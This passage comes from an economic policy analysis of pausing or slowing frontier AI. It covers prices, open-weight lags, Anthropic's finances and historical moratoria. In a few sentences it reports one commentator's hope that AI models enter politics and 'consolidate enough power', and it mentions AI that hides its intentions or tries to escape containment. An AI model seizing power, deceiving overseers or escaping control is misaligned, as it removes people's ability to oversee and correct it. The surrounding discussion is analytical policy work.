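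Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both arguments. They point out that training costs are small compared with the market. By their rough figures, OpenAI spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running its models, and brings in more than $10 billion. A market of that size can support several companies that each pay for their own training.

They also stress how cheaply followers can catch up. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. One reason is that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, according to an estimate Goldstein and Salib cite. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. Another is that performance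 rises slowly with compute, so a model nearly as good needs far less of it.

They argue that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, which depends more on well-designed problems and practice environments than on records of what customers typed. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer is easy to check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. They concede that customer data might matter more if AI had to learn practical work, such as an electrician's, by watching people. A long freeze could also make customer data more valuable, because companies that could not train stronger models would compete by adapting their old ones to their customers.

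Goldstein and Salib treat slowing AI for safety as a separate question, but their argument applies to it. Followers catch up because they are free to train models near the leader's level and because researchers keep finding cheaper methods. A ban on models more capable than the leader's would change neither, and the leader's profits would shrink. A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would stop training costs from falling and could protect the leader for much longer.

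### When market power is worth having

A company may not spend billions on a new model if rivals can copy it the next day, so Goldstein and Salib think some market power can be good for customers. Drawing on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, they argue that innovation is fastest when competition pushes companies forward but still lets them profit. On this view, today's AI industry may be close to ideal, because the frontier companies can earn high profits for a few months before followers compete those profits away and the leaders have to invent something new.

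This defence of market power is much weaker during a freeze. High profits are tolerable because they pay for better models, but in a freeze the leading company would keep the profits without building anything better. The defence still has some force in a mild slowdown, when companies continue to compete to be first. It could also apply if the rules made the leader spend the money on safety research, although the benefits would then go more to the public than to the leader's customers.

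Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with yearly revenue of $10 trillion in a world economy of $672 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion, and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. If weak competition allowed margins of 30% on the same revenue, each company would make $3 trillion.

### Fast progress could concentrate power too

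Continuing at full speed might entrench a leader more than slowing down would. If AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, a small lead could turn into a large one. Suppose the leader's model helps improve itself and rises from 10 to 40, while the follower stays at 8. The leader can charge $34, and the buyer still gains only $6. If the follower's AI also improved fourfold, to 32, the price would be $10 and the buyer would gain $30. The buyer therefore benefits from self-improvement only if it spreads to the follower.

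A leader that far ahead might not want to sell its best model. It could keep the model in-house and use it to take over its customers' businesses and to build even better models. Scher and colleagues fear this kind of control, in which a few people command a superintelligence, and an economic model of prices cannot represent it.

Some opponents of a pause would welcome some concentration of power. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a supporter of a pause who became warier of it after talking to antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra thinks that lobbyists and businesses threatened by AI would capture the regulation, but hopes for a fast transfer of power to capable and benevolent AIs or human-AI hybrids. In one version of this hope, models from Anthropic or OpenAI enter politics and "consolidate enough power" to improve decisions. That should worry anyone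 who opposes a slowdown mainly because it would leave a few companies in control.

Antra also gives a reason to expect followers to gain from a pause. Smaller groups could already do useful research on AI capabilities without much compute, antra argues, but it is rarely worthwhile because the frontier companies will probably make the same discoveries first. If those companies stopped, the research would become more attractive. Antra sees this as one reason a pause would not last long. It also suggests that a pause would not protect the leaders from competition.

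It is uncertain which danger is greater. Followers have caught up quickly so far, but people were doing most of the research then, and a leader whose AI does the research may be harder to copy. A slowdown that limited how leaders use their newest models in-house could stop the gap from widening while followers caught up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is such a limit, but it is very short compared with a lead of several months.

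### Rules that would limit entrenchment

The surest protection is to keep the follower in the market, which a threshold can do by exempting small firms or weaker models. The pause supporter in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* would regulate only models above a certain capacity and expects startups to flourish below it. A revenue-based exemption would be simpler to apply, but small companies can also build dangerous models, and falling training costs make this easier every year. A threshold based on the model's capabilities deals with that risk. The ceiling should not be lower than the best model already on sale, or competitors could not legally match the leader. The government could also pay for safety assessments, so a follower nearing the threshold would not face the $20 million bill that drove it out in the earlier example.

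If the follower left anyway, the remaining remedies would have very different effects on prices.

| Remedy when the leader has no rival | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $0 |
| A duty to serve everyone on equal terms | $10 | $0 |
| A price cap of $4 | $4 | $6 |
| A public model of quality 6, sold at cost | $6 | $4 |
| An open-weight model of quality 8, which any company can run and sell | $4 | $6 |

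An access duty protects companies that build products on someone else's model. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a proprietary model can be used only through an interface its owner controls. The owner could give its own legal-research product faster answers than it gives a startup selling a similar one. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes forbidding unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. Such a rule would be especially useful during a slowdown, when the startup could not count on another company to release a better model soon. But a monopolist could obey the rule and still charge every customer the same high price. The rule would also have to let companies refuse customers likely to misuse the model.

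Regulators could control prices directly, as they do for some utilities. Narechania and Sitaraman have proposed treating AI companies similarly. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster, because nobody, including the government, can forecast which approaches to AI will succeed, and the industry needs many companies making large bets. Their objection is strong while models are improving quickly, but weaker during a freeze, when there are fewer bets to discourage and regulators have time to learn what a model costs to run. A price cap would still be hard to enforce, because the leader could quietly serve a weaker version of its model. If that version had a quality of 7, buyers paying $4 would gain $3 instead of $6. Regulators might also keep the cap long after competition had returned.

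Goldstein and Salib also discuss a proposal to distribute AI companies' profits to their users. They object that the companies currently put all their profits into research, so there is nothing to distribute. A slowdown that cut spending on training would weaken this objection, because the companies would keep some of that money as profit. A tax on the extra profit would be simpler than changing how the companies are run, and Goldstein and Salib generally prefer taxation as a way to share the gains from AI.

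Public AI services could limit prices without a regulator having to set them. In the example, a public model with a quality of only 6 brings the leader's price down from $10 to $6, so a public service could help customers without winning at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government project could win there, because it would have to compete for scarce chips and for engineers who reportedly receive offers of $100 million. They also fear that public money would replace private investment, though they would support a public project with a specific goal that the market was unlikely to pursue. A freeze would make a public project easier, because its engineers would be trying to catch up with a frontier that was no longer advancing.

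Open-weight models can do the same job at little public expense, because any company with enough chips can run them and compete on price. A slowdown that banned them would remove one of the best protections against a private monopoly. But nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so governments may allow open weights only for models well below the level they consider dangerous. Customers would then have cheap access to older abilities, while the leader could still charge a high price for the newest ones.

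## What AI prices, profits and performance gaps show

Whether customers would lose from a slowdown depends partly on how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders and how far competition pushes prices down. Since 2022, other companies have caught up quickly and prices have fallen fast, but these figures come from a period when the leaders were racing one another.

### The price of a fixed ability

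AI companies usually charge developers per token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. To track the price of an ability, researchers choose a test score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and calculate how fast the price falls each year. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI did this for six tests and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. The rates for different scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

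The highest annual rates can mislead, because a price that drops 30-fold in six months counts as falling 900-fold a year even if it then stops changing. The steepest declines came in the last year of Epoch AI's data, and the group was unsure whether they would continue.

Stanford University's yearly AI Index tracked the price of one level of ability over a longer period. In November 2022, using a model that scored as well as GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens. About 23 months later, it cost $0.07. The price had fallen roughly 280-fold, or 19-fold per year.

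*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a larger dataset and found a lower rate. The price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The rate depends heavily on the test. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

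Newer models also need fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which relays an Epoch AI comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but if the newer model cost three times as much per token, the total cost would have fallen only 2.9-fold.

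### The price of the best model and of a whole task

Few customers have seen their bills fall this fast, because they rarely keep buying the same level of ability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by market tier rather than by ability. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years, a fall of 47% a year, and the price of mid-tier models halved every 1.55 years, a fall of 36% a year. A buyer who stays in one tier gets a better model each year, but the price falls only moderately.

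Someone who always wants the best model may save nothing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required more expensive models.

The average price businesses pay per token has also fallen, by about three quarters in a year, according to spending records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, cited in Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026). Part of that fall could come from customers moving to smaller models. The figure also doesn't show what a finished task costs. If a task once took a million tokens, and an AI agent now uses six million to do it more thoroughly, the cost rises from $10 to $15.

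Total spending has gone up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than compute costs were falling. A slowdown could therefore reduce what businesses spend on AI and still leave them worse off, if the AI use they gave up would have been worth more to them than it cost.

### Why prices fell and what a freeze would stop

Cheaper and better-suited hardware explains some of the decline. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

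Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Competition among the companies hosting these models keeps profit margins low, so a lower price mostly reflects a lower cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

The evidence on the effect of competition is more circumstantial. According to a16z, competition among hosts of open-weight models reduced margins and prices. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an account of price cuts in 2024, reports that DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model by 46% after release. That timing fits a price war, but more efficient software could have allowed the same cut.

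Anthropic's own accounts show some pressure on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contract discounts lowered the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, and suggests that rivals' price cuts may have been a cause. This was only about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. The price reductions came with new model versions, which matters more for a slowdown. Developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of old models, so a rule that delayed new versions could also delay price cuts, even while costs were falling.

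The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much of the fall in AI prices would continue if frontier models stopped improving. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year and algorithms account for a factor of three, everything else accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

| What continues | Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year of work that costs $1 today | Cost after two years |
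|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the recent pace | 5 to 10 times | 10–20 cents | 1–4 cents |
| Better algorithms only | 3 times | 33 cents | 11 cents |
| Cheaper hardware and competition only | 1.7 to 3.3 times | 30–60 cents | 9–36 cents |

A limit on the largest training runs would leave most of these forces in place, so today's abilities would probably get much cheaper for at least a year or two. Prices would then fall more slowly, because developers make small models cheaper partly by training them on stronger models' answers. A ban on research into better algorithms, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, would immediately prevent more of the price decline. Under either policy, cheaper tokens would not help customers who are waiting for something no current model can do.

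### How far open-weight models trail

How much open-weight models hold down a leader's prices depends on how far they trail it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by counting the days back from each open-weight model to the first public closed model that matched its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

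On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Other measures give longer lags:

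| Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average across many tests since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The task-length figure is from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the cyber figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last two rows are from *How far behind are open models?*, which suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Developers may have trained these models, deliberately or not, on material close to the test questions. If so, the price declines described above are also somewhat overstated, because those estimates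 rely largely on public tests and many of the cheapest models are open-weight. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may reach a score in private long before they release a model, which would make the true gap between open and closed models wider.

Open-weight developers have nearly closed a gap before. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, combined four tests into a score out of 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

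Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. On tasks that take a person less than eight hours, either kind of model would be good enough. This fits the theory that a leader can charge extra only for what its followers can't match.

If closed developers stopped and open-weight developers carried on, these lags suggest open-weight models would catch up in three to ten months. It could take longer, because open-weight developers would have no new frontier models to learn from.

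### Market shares and switching

Revenue is an imperfect guide to market share, but it shows how quickly positions can change. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic, its main rival, had $4.59 billion, about a third as much. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, more than twice OpenAI's total for 2025. OpenAI grew as well, so these figures don't give current market shares.

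Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying for what they used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost and reliability. Both trends should make it even easier for customers to leave.

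It is harder to tell how many customers leave. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. Many of them could still have left. If ten customers each paid $1, four left, and the other six now pay $15 each, retention is 900% even though 40% have gone. Many businesses also buy from several AI companies and can move work between them without closing an account.

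Anthropic has been trying to make it harder for its customers to switch to competitors. Kahn writes that it offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. These contracts would help a leader most if customers signed them just before a slowdown, because a follower that caught up would have to wait for them to expire to win those customers.

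### Would the leaders profit from a slowdown?

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale help test whether a slowdown would simply make the leading AI companies richer. Its sales have grown enormously, but it has not consistently made an operating profit.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion |
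| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

Anthropic uses more of its compute for research than for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers is consistent with this, but Kahn puts research at $9.7 billion, which is more than Downing's total for all compute. The exact split is therefore uncertain, though research is the larger part in both accounts. Lifland and colleagues'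 rule, which would reserve 70% of compute for customers, would roughly reverse Anthropic's present split.

A slowdown could save much of that research money. By Downing's total, about $6.5 billion of compute in the first half was not spent on serving customers. Halving that spending would have saved $3.2 billion and turned an operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of about $2.6 billion. Serving customers costs Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so it would have taken a 23% drop in revenue to cancel the saving. For a company whose sales more than doubled in one quarter, delaying a model could easily reduce revenue by that much, especially if rivals released theirs on time. If every company slowed together, customers would have fewer reasons to leave, and Anthropic might well be better off for a while.

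Anthropic can save this money only if it can stop paying for the chips or find another use for them. At first it could move them from research to serving customers and give up the expensive short-term rentals. Its long-term commitments, which total about $895 billion, are a bigger problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments outside that total.

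Rijo says the commitments stretch over about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's annual rate in the third quarter at close to $40 billion for compute and infrastructure spending and $68 billion for revenue. If sales stopped growing but customers stayed, Anthropic could perhaps cover the average payment. It would struggle if payments were concentrated in the next few years or if open-weight rivals forced it to cut prices sharply. Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill no matter how little compute it uses, but in June its own customers had committed to only $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

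In its S-1 filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and that it would pace development only if the rest of the industry did too. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in these filings, and a month later Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run. Still, the filing is consistent with Anthropic expecting that slowing down alone would hurt it and that it might benefit from a short, shared slowdown.

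OpenAI's 2025 costs were $34 billion, about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and it lost $20.9 billion on its operations. It then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Spending less on research would reduce its losses, but with losses this large, it depends on investors who are paying for future growth. They might be less willing to cover those losses if OpenAI were not allowed to build better models.

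The effect of a slowdown on cloud companies would depend on their contracts with AI companies. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. A short slowdown would barely affect cloud companies if their customers still had to pay, but a long one could leave them with half-empty data centres and customers that couldn't pay. Google, which owns both a frontier laboratory and a cloud business, could absorb a few bad years more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

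### The withdrawal of June 2026

The closest thing to an experiment began on 12 June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Because the order was sudden and didn't depend on how well the models were selling, economists could in principle learn from comparing customers' behaviour, rivals' usage and prices before, during and after those 19 days.

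No good public data exist for that comparison. Quarterly revenue is too coarse. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, which included almost the whole withdrawal, and growth slowed only after the models came back. Growth that fast could still hide a real loss. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day on average that quarter. If it had lost a tenth of that for 19 days, it would have lost about $240 million, and without that loss revenue would have grown by 149%.

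The slower third quarter is inconclusive too. Some customers might have moved to rivals in June and stayed there, which would have reduced later sales, but Mowshowitz gives other explanations, including dissatisfaction with several of Anthropic's models, a strong competing model from OpenAI, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and a possible summer lull. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Sales therefore kept growing after the withdrawal, but nobody knows how fast they would have grown without it.

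The models were also very new. One was presumably Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates had come out only three days before the order, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably have caused much more disruption, and would have been a better test of how easily they can switch.

Researchers could answer some of these questions with daily records from a marketplace that sells many companies' models. If use of a rival's best model jumped on 13 June and fell back in July, customers were switching freely. If use stayed high after the jump, a leading company could lose its customers after even a short interruption. If a rival raised its prices during those weeks, that would be direct evidence that competition from Anthropic's models had been keeping them down.

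Even perfect records would only describe one company losing a product while its competitors kept theirs. In an industry-wide slowdown, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and investors might stop funding losses. The training delays at OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November don't show the effects of such a slowdown either, because each company acted while others carried on. The market data can put rough numbers on the theory, but they come from companies that expected their rivals to release something better within months.

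## What happened when other technologies were paused or strictly regulated

Scientists and governments have deliberately slowed other technologies, and the results give some idea of how long an AI slowdown might last and which companies would gain from it.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, distinguishes moratoria that end quickly from those that become indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. His examples of lasting ones include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

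A government could ban AI indefinitely from the start, extend a temporary pause, or set rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. A growing overhang would also make governments more nervous about lifting the pause.

| Technology | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Who gained |
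|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | 7 months | A conference that agreed on safety guidelines | Biologists, and later biotechnology companies |
| Gain-of-function research | New US funding for some experiments on three kinds of virus | 38 months | A federal review procedure | Possibly laboratories with other funding |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe | New approvals | Over 5 years | Labelling rules and a trade dispute | Organic and other non-GM producers |
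| Nuclear power in Germany | The oldest reactors, then all of them | Planned for 3 months, now permanent | Nothing | Coal, gas and renewable energy producers |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Most new construction, without a ban | Decades | Two new reactors, so far | Coal and gas producers |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that it could turn harmless microbes into ones that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone complied.

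About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, with lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its counterparts abroad then issued.

Biologists learned little about the dangers of recombinant DNA from the pause itself. Berg (2004) admits in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the conference had few data to go on. The evidence came afterwards, from hundreds of millions of experiments that caused no documented harm to public health. This supports Gans's argument that society often has to use a technology to learn about it. But biologists could work in sealed laboratories with weakened microbes, and it is much less clear how to contain an AI that is trying to escape.

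Biologists benefited most from the 1970s pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Paul Berg thinks they avoided restrictive laws because they had raised the alarm themselves and let reporters watch them argue at the 1975 Asilomar conference. He isn't a neutral judge, because he helped to organise the conference, and critics complained that it ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. The pause probably didn't delay useful products much. They didn't arrive in large numbers until the mid-1980s, mainly because the science was harder than expected.

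Berg doubted that Asilomar's approach would work for later controversies, in which people had money at stake or held irreconcilable moral views. The participants at Asilomar wanted the research to continue, had good reason to compromise, and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form.

### Gain-of-function research

Scientists do gain-of-function research to learn how microbes might evolve in nature. They give a microbe new or stronger abilities, for example by making a flu virus spread more easily. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the United States stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air.

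The U.S. government (2014) intended its review to take 12 months, but it took 38, from October 2014 to December 2017. An advisory board took 20 months to finish its recommendations. Officials then spent another 18 months, which accounted for much of the overrun, turning them into a procedure for reviewing projects.

The pause was also narrow. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that it affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. Computer modelling continued, as did work that didn't depend on federal money.

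The review produced a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, along with eight criteria for funding, but it didn't settle the argument. One criterion required that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted stricter rules, told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that some questions can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, so projects asking them would always meet this criterion, however useless the answer. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the new procedure working before the pause ended. Researchers whose work had been on hold were relieved.

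NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended what Barnett classed as a temporary pause, but the government later wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) described as a pause until a safer policy was ready. The safer policy took more than 14 months.

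*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the pause with a ban on federal funding. The ban covers dangerous enhancements of any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it the first explicit prohibition. Borderline projects may eventually proceed after independent review, but their funding remains suspended until the new system is in place. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance.

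The ban does not cover privately funded work, which would take new legislation to stop. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational research also remains legal unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a threat. Private laboratories and foreign governments could therefore take over some of the research, but it is too early to know whether they will.

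### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required it to stop. Several member governments had announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the labelling rules were in force and approvals had resumed.

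GM crops have not spread widely in Europe. Farmers there grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban GM cultivation on their own territory, and most have done so. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock.

Better safety evidence did little to reduce European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. But many opponents also had ethical objections or distrusted the seed companies, and safety research could not resolve those concerns. A plan to end an AI pause once researchers show that AI is safe could run into the same problem, since some supporters of the pause would mainly want to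 protect jobs or limit the power of AI companies.

Organic and other non-GM producers kept a protected market, while farmers in the Americas sold GM feed to Europe. European plant scientists lost work. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States.

Berg found it paradoxical that countries that ban GM food accept medicines made with the same techniques. One likely reason is that patients can see what a medicine does for them, whereas shoppers gain little from a crop that is easier to grow. If so, voters would more readily accept a long pause on AI that mostly saves companies money than on AI that treats disease.

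### Nuclear power

Barnett uses Germany as an example of a temporary pause that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. Parliament then voted to close every reactor, and the last three stopped in April 2023.

But Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The three-month pause that followed let the government return to the earlier policy. The case is therefore better evidence that pauses become permanent where a strong movement already wants a ban than that they do so by themselves.

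Building a reactor remained legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. Barnett attributes this partly to regulators who could keep tightening the rules. But utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive.

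Delay is especially costly for reactors because interest builds up for years before the owner sells any electricity. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion at 8% and spends it all at the start. If construction takes 6 years, it owes $7.9 billion by the time the reactor opens. If changing rules stretch construction to 12 years, it owes $12.6 billion, even if the new rules require no extra equipment. The two latest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

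American operators learned to run their existing reactors much more reliably during these decades, but the industry lost many of the people who knew how to build new ones. During a long pause on AI training, companies could similarly get better at using and securing current models while the teams that train new ones break up. Losing those teams would slow development after the pause, an effect missing from the overhang argument.

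Coal and gas producers gained because they supplied much of the electricity that nuclear reactors would have produced. Limiting the danger from reactors therefore exposed the public to more harm from air pollution.

### How well Barnett's distinction holds up

Recombinant DNA research fits Barnett's category of short halts, and Germany's nuclear shutdown fits his category of lasting ones. The other cases are harder to classify. Barnett listed gain-of-function research as a short halt, but it has moved towards a lasting one since he wrote. Europe lifted its halt on GM approvals but still grows hardly any GM crops. American nuclear construction slowed without a moratorium.

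The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests that he cites collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The treaty came two years later, and it probably lasted in part because it allowed underground tests, which let the nuclear powers keep developing their weapons. A treaty that halted all frontier AI research would require them to give up much more.

These cases seem to differ mainly in who wanted the restriction to end and how much power they had. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 wanted to start again and largely wrote the conditions for doing so. German reactor owners also wanted to restart, but they faced a large, long-established opposition. Frontier AI companies would have very strong financial reasons to get a pause lifted, which makes a permanent ban less likely than Barnett's argument about proof suggests, although public hostility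 to AI could make one more likely.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for having gone unusually well or badly. Asilomar might be much less famous if recombinant DNA had turned out to be dangerous, or if scientists had ignored Berg's letter as AI companies ignored the one in 2023. Such histories also leave out minor restrictions that ended quietly and technologies abandoned before they became important. The share of famous moratoria that became permanent therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI pause would become permanent. A fairer test would be to list every pause that a country's regulators and research agencies ordered over a set period and record how each one ended.

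### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted how companies could use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It took effect for many companies on the same day, 25 May 2018, which makes its effects on competition easier to measure.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times, starting just before the deadline, through a connection that made them look like a visitor from France. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

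HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one vendor's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500.

| Change since just before the deadline | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | About 0 |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | About +1% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

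Websites mostly dropped small vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 99% of the time. But concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%.

This suggests that regulation can favour large companies for reasons other than compliance costs. Websites may have trusted large vendors to keep them out of legal trouble, or just preferred their products. If a hospital could be fined for using an AI model that broke the safety rules, it might choose the best-known developer even if a smaller one was cheaper and equally safe. Public certificates for models that pass safety tests would reduce that advantage.

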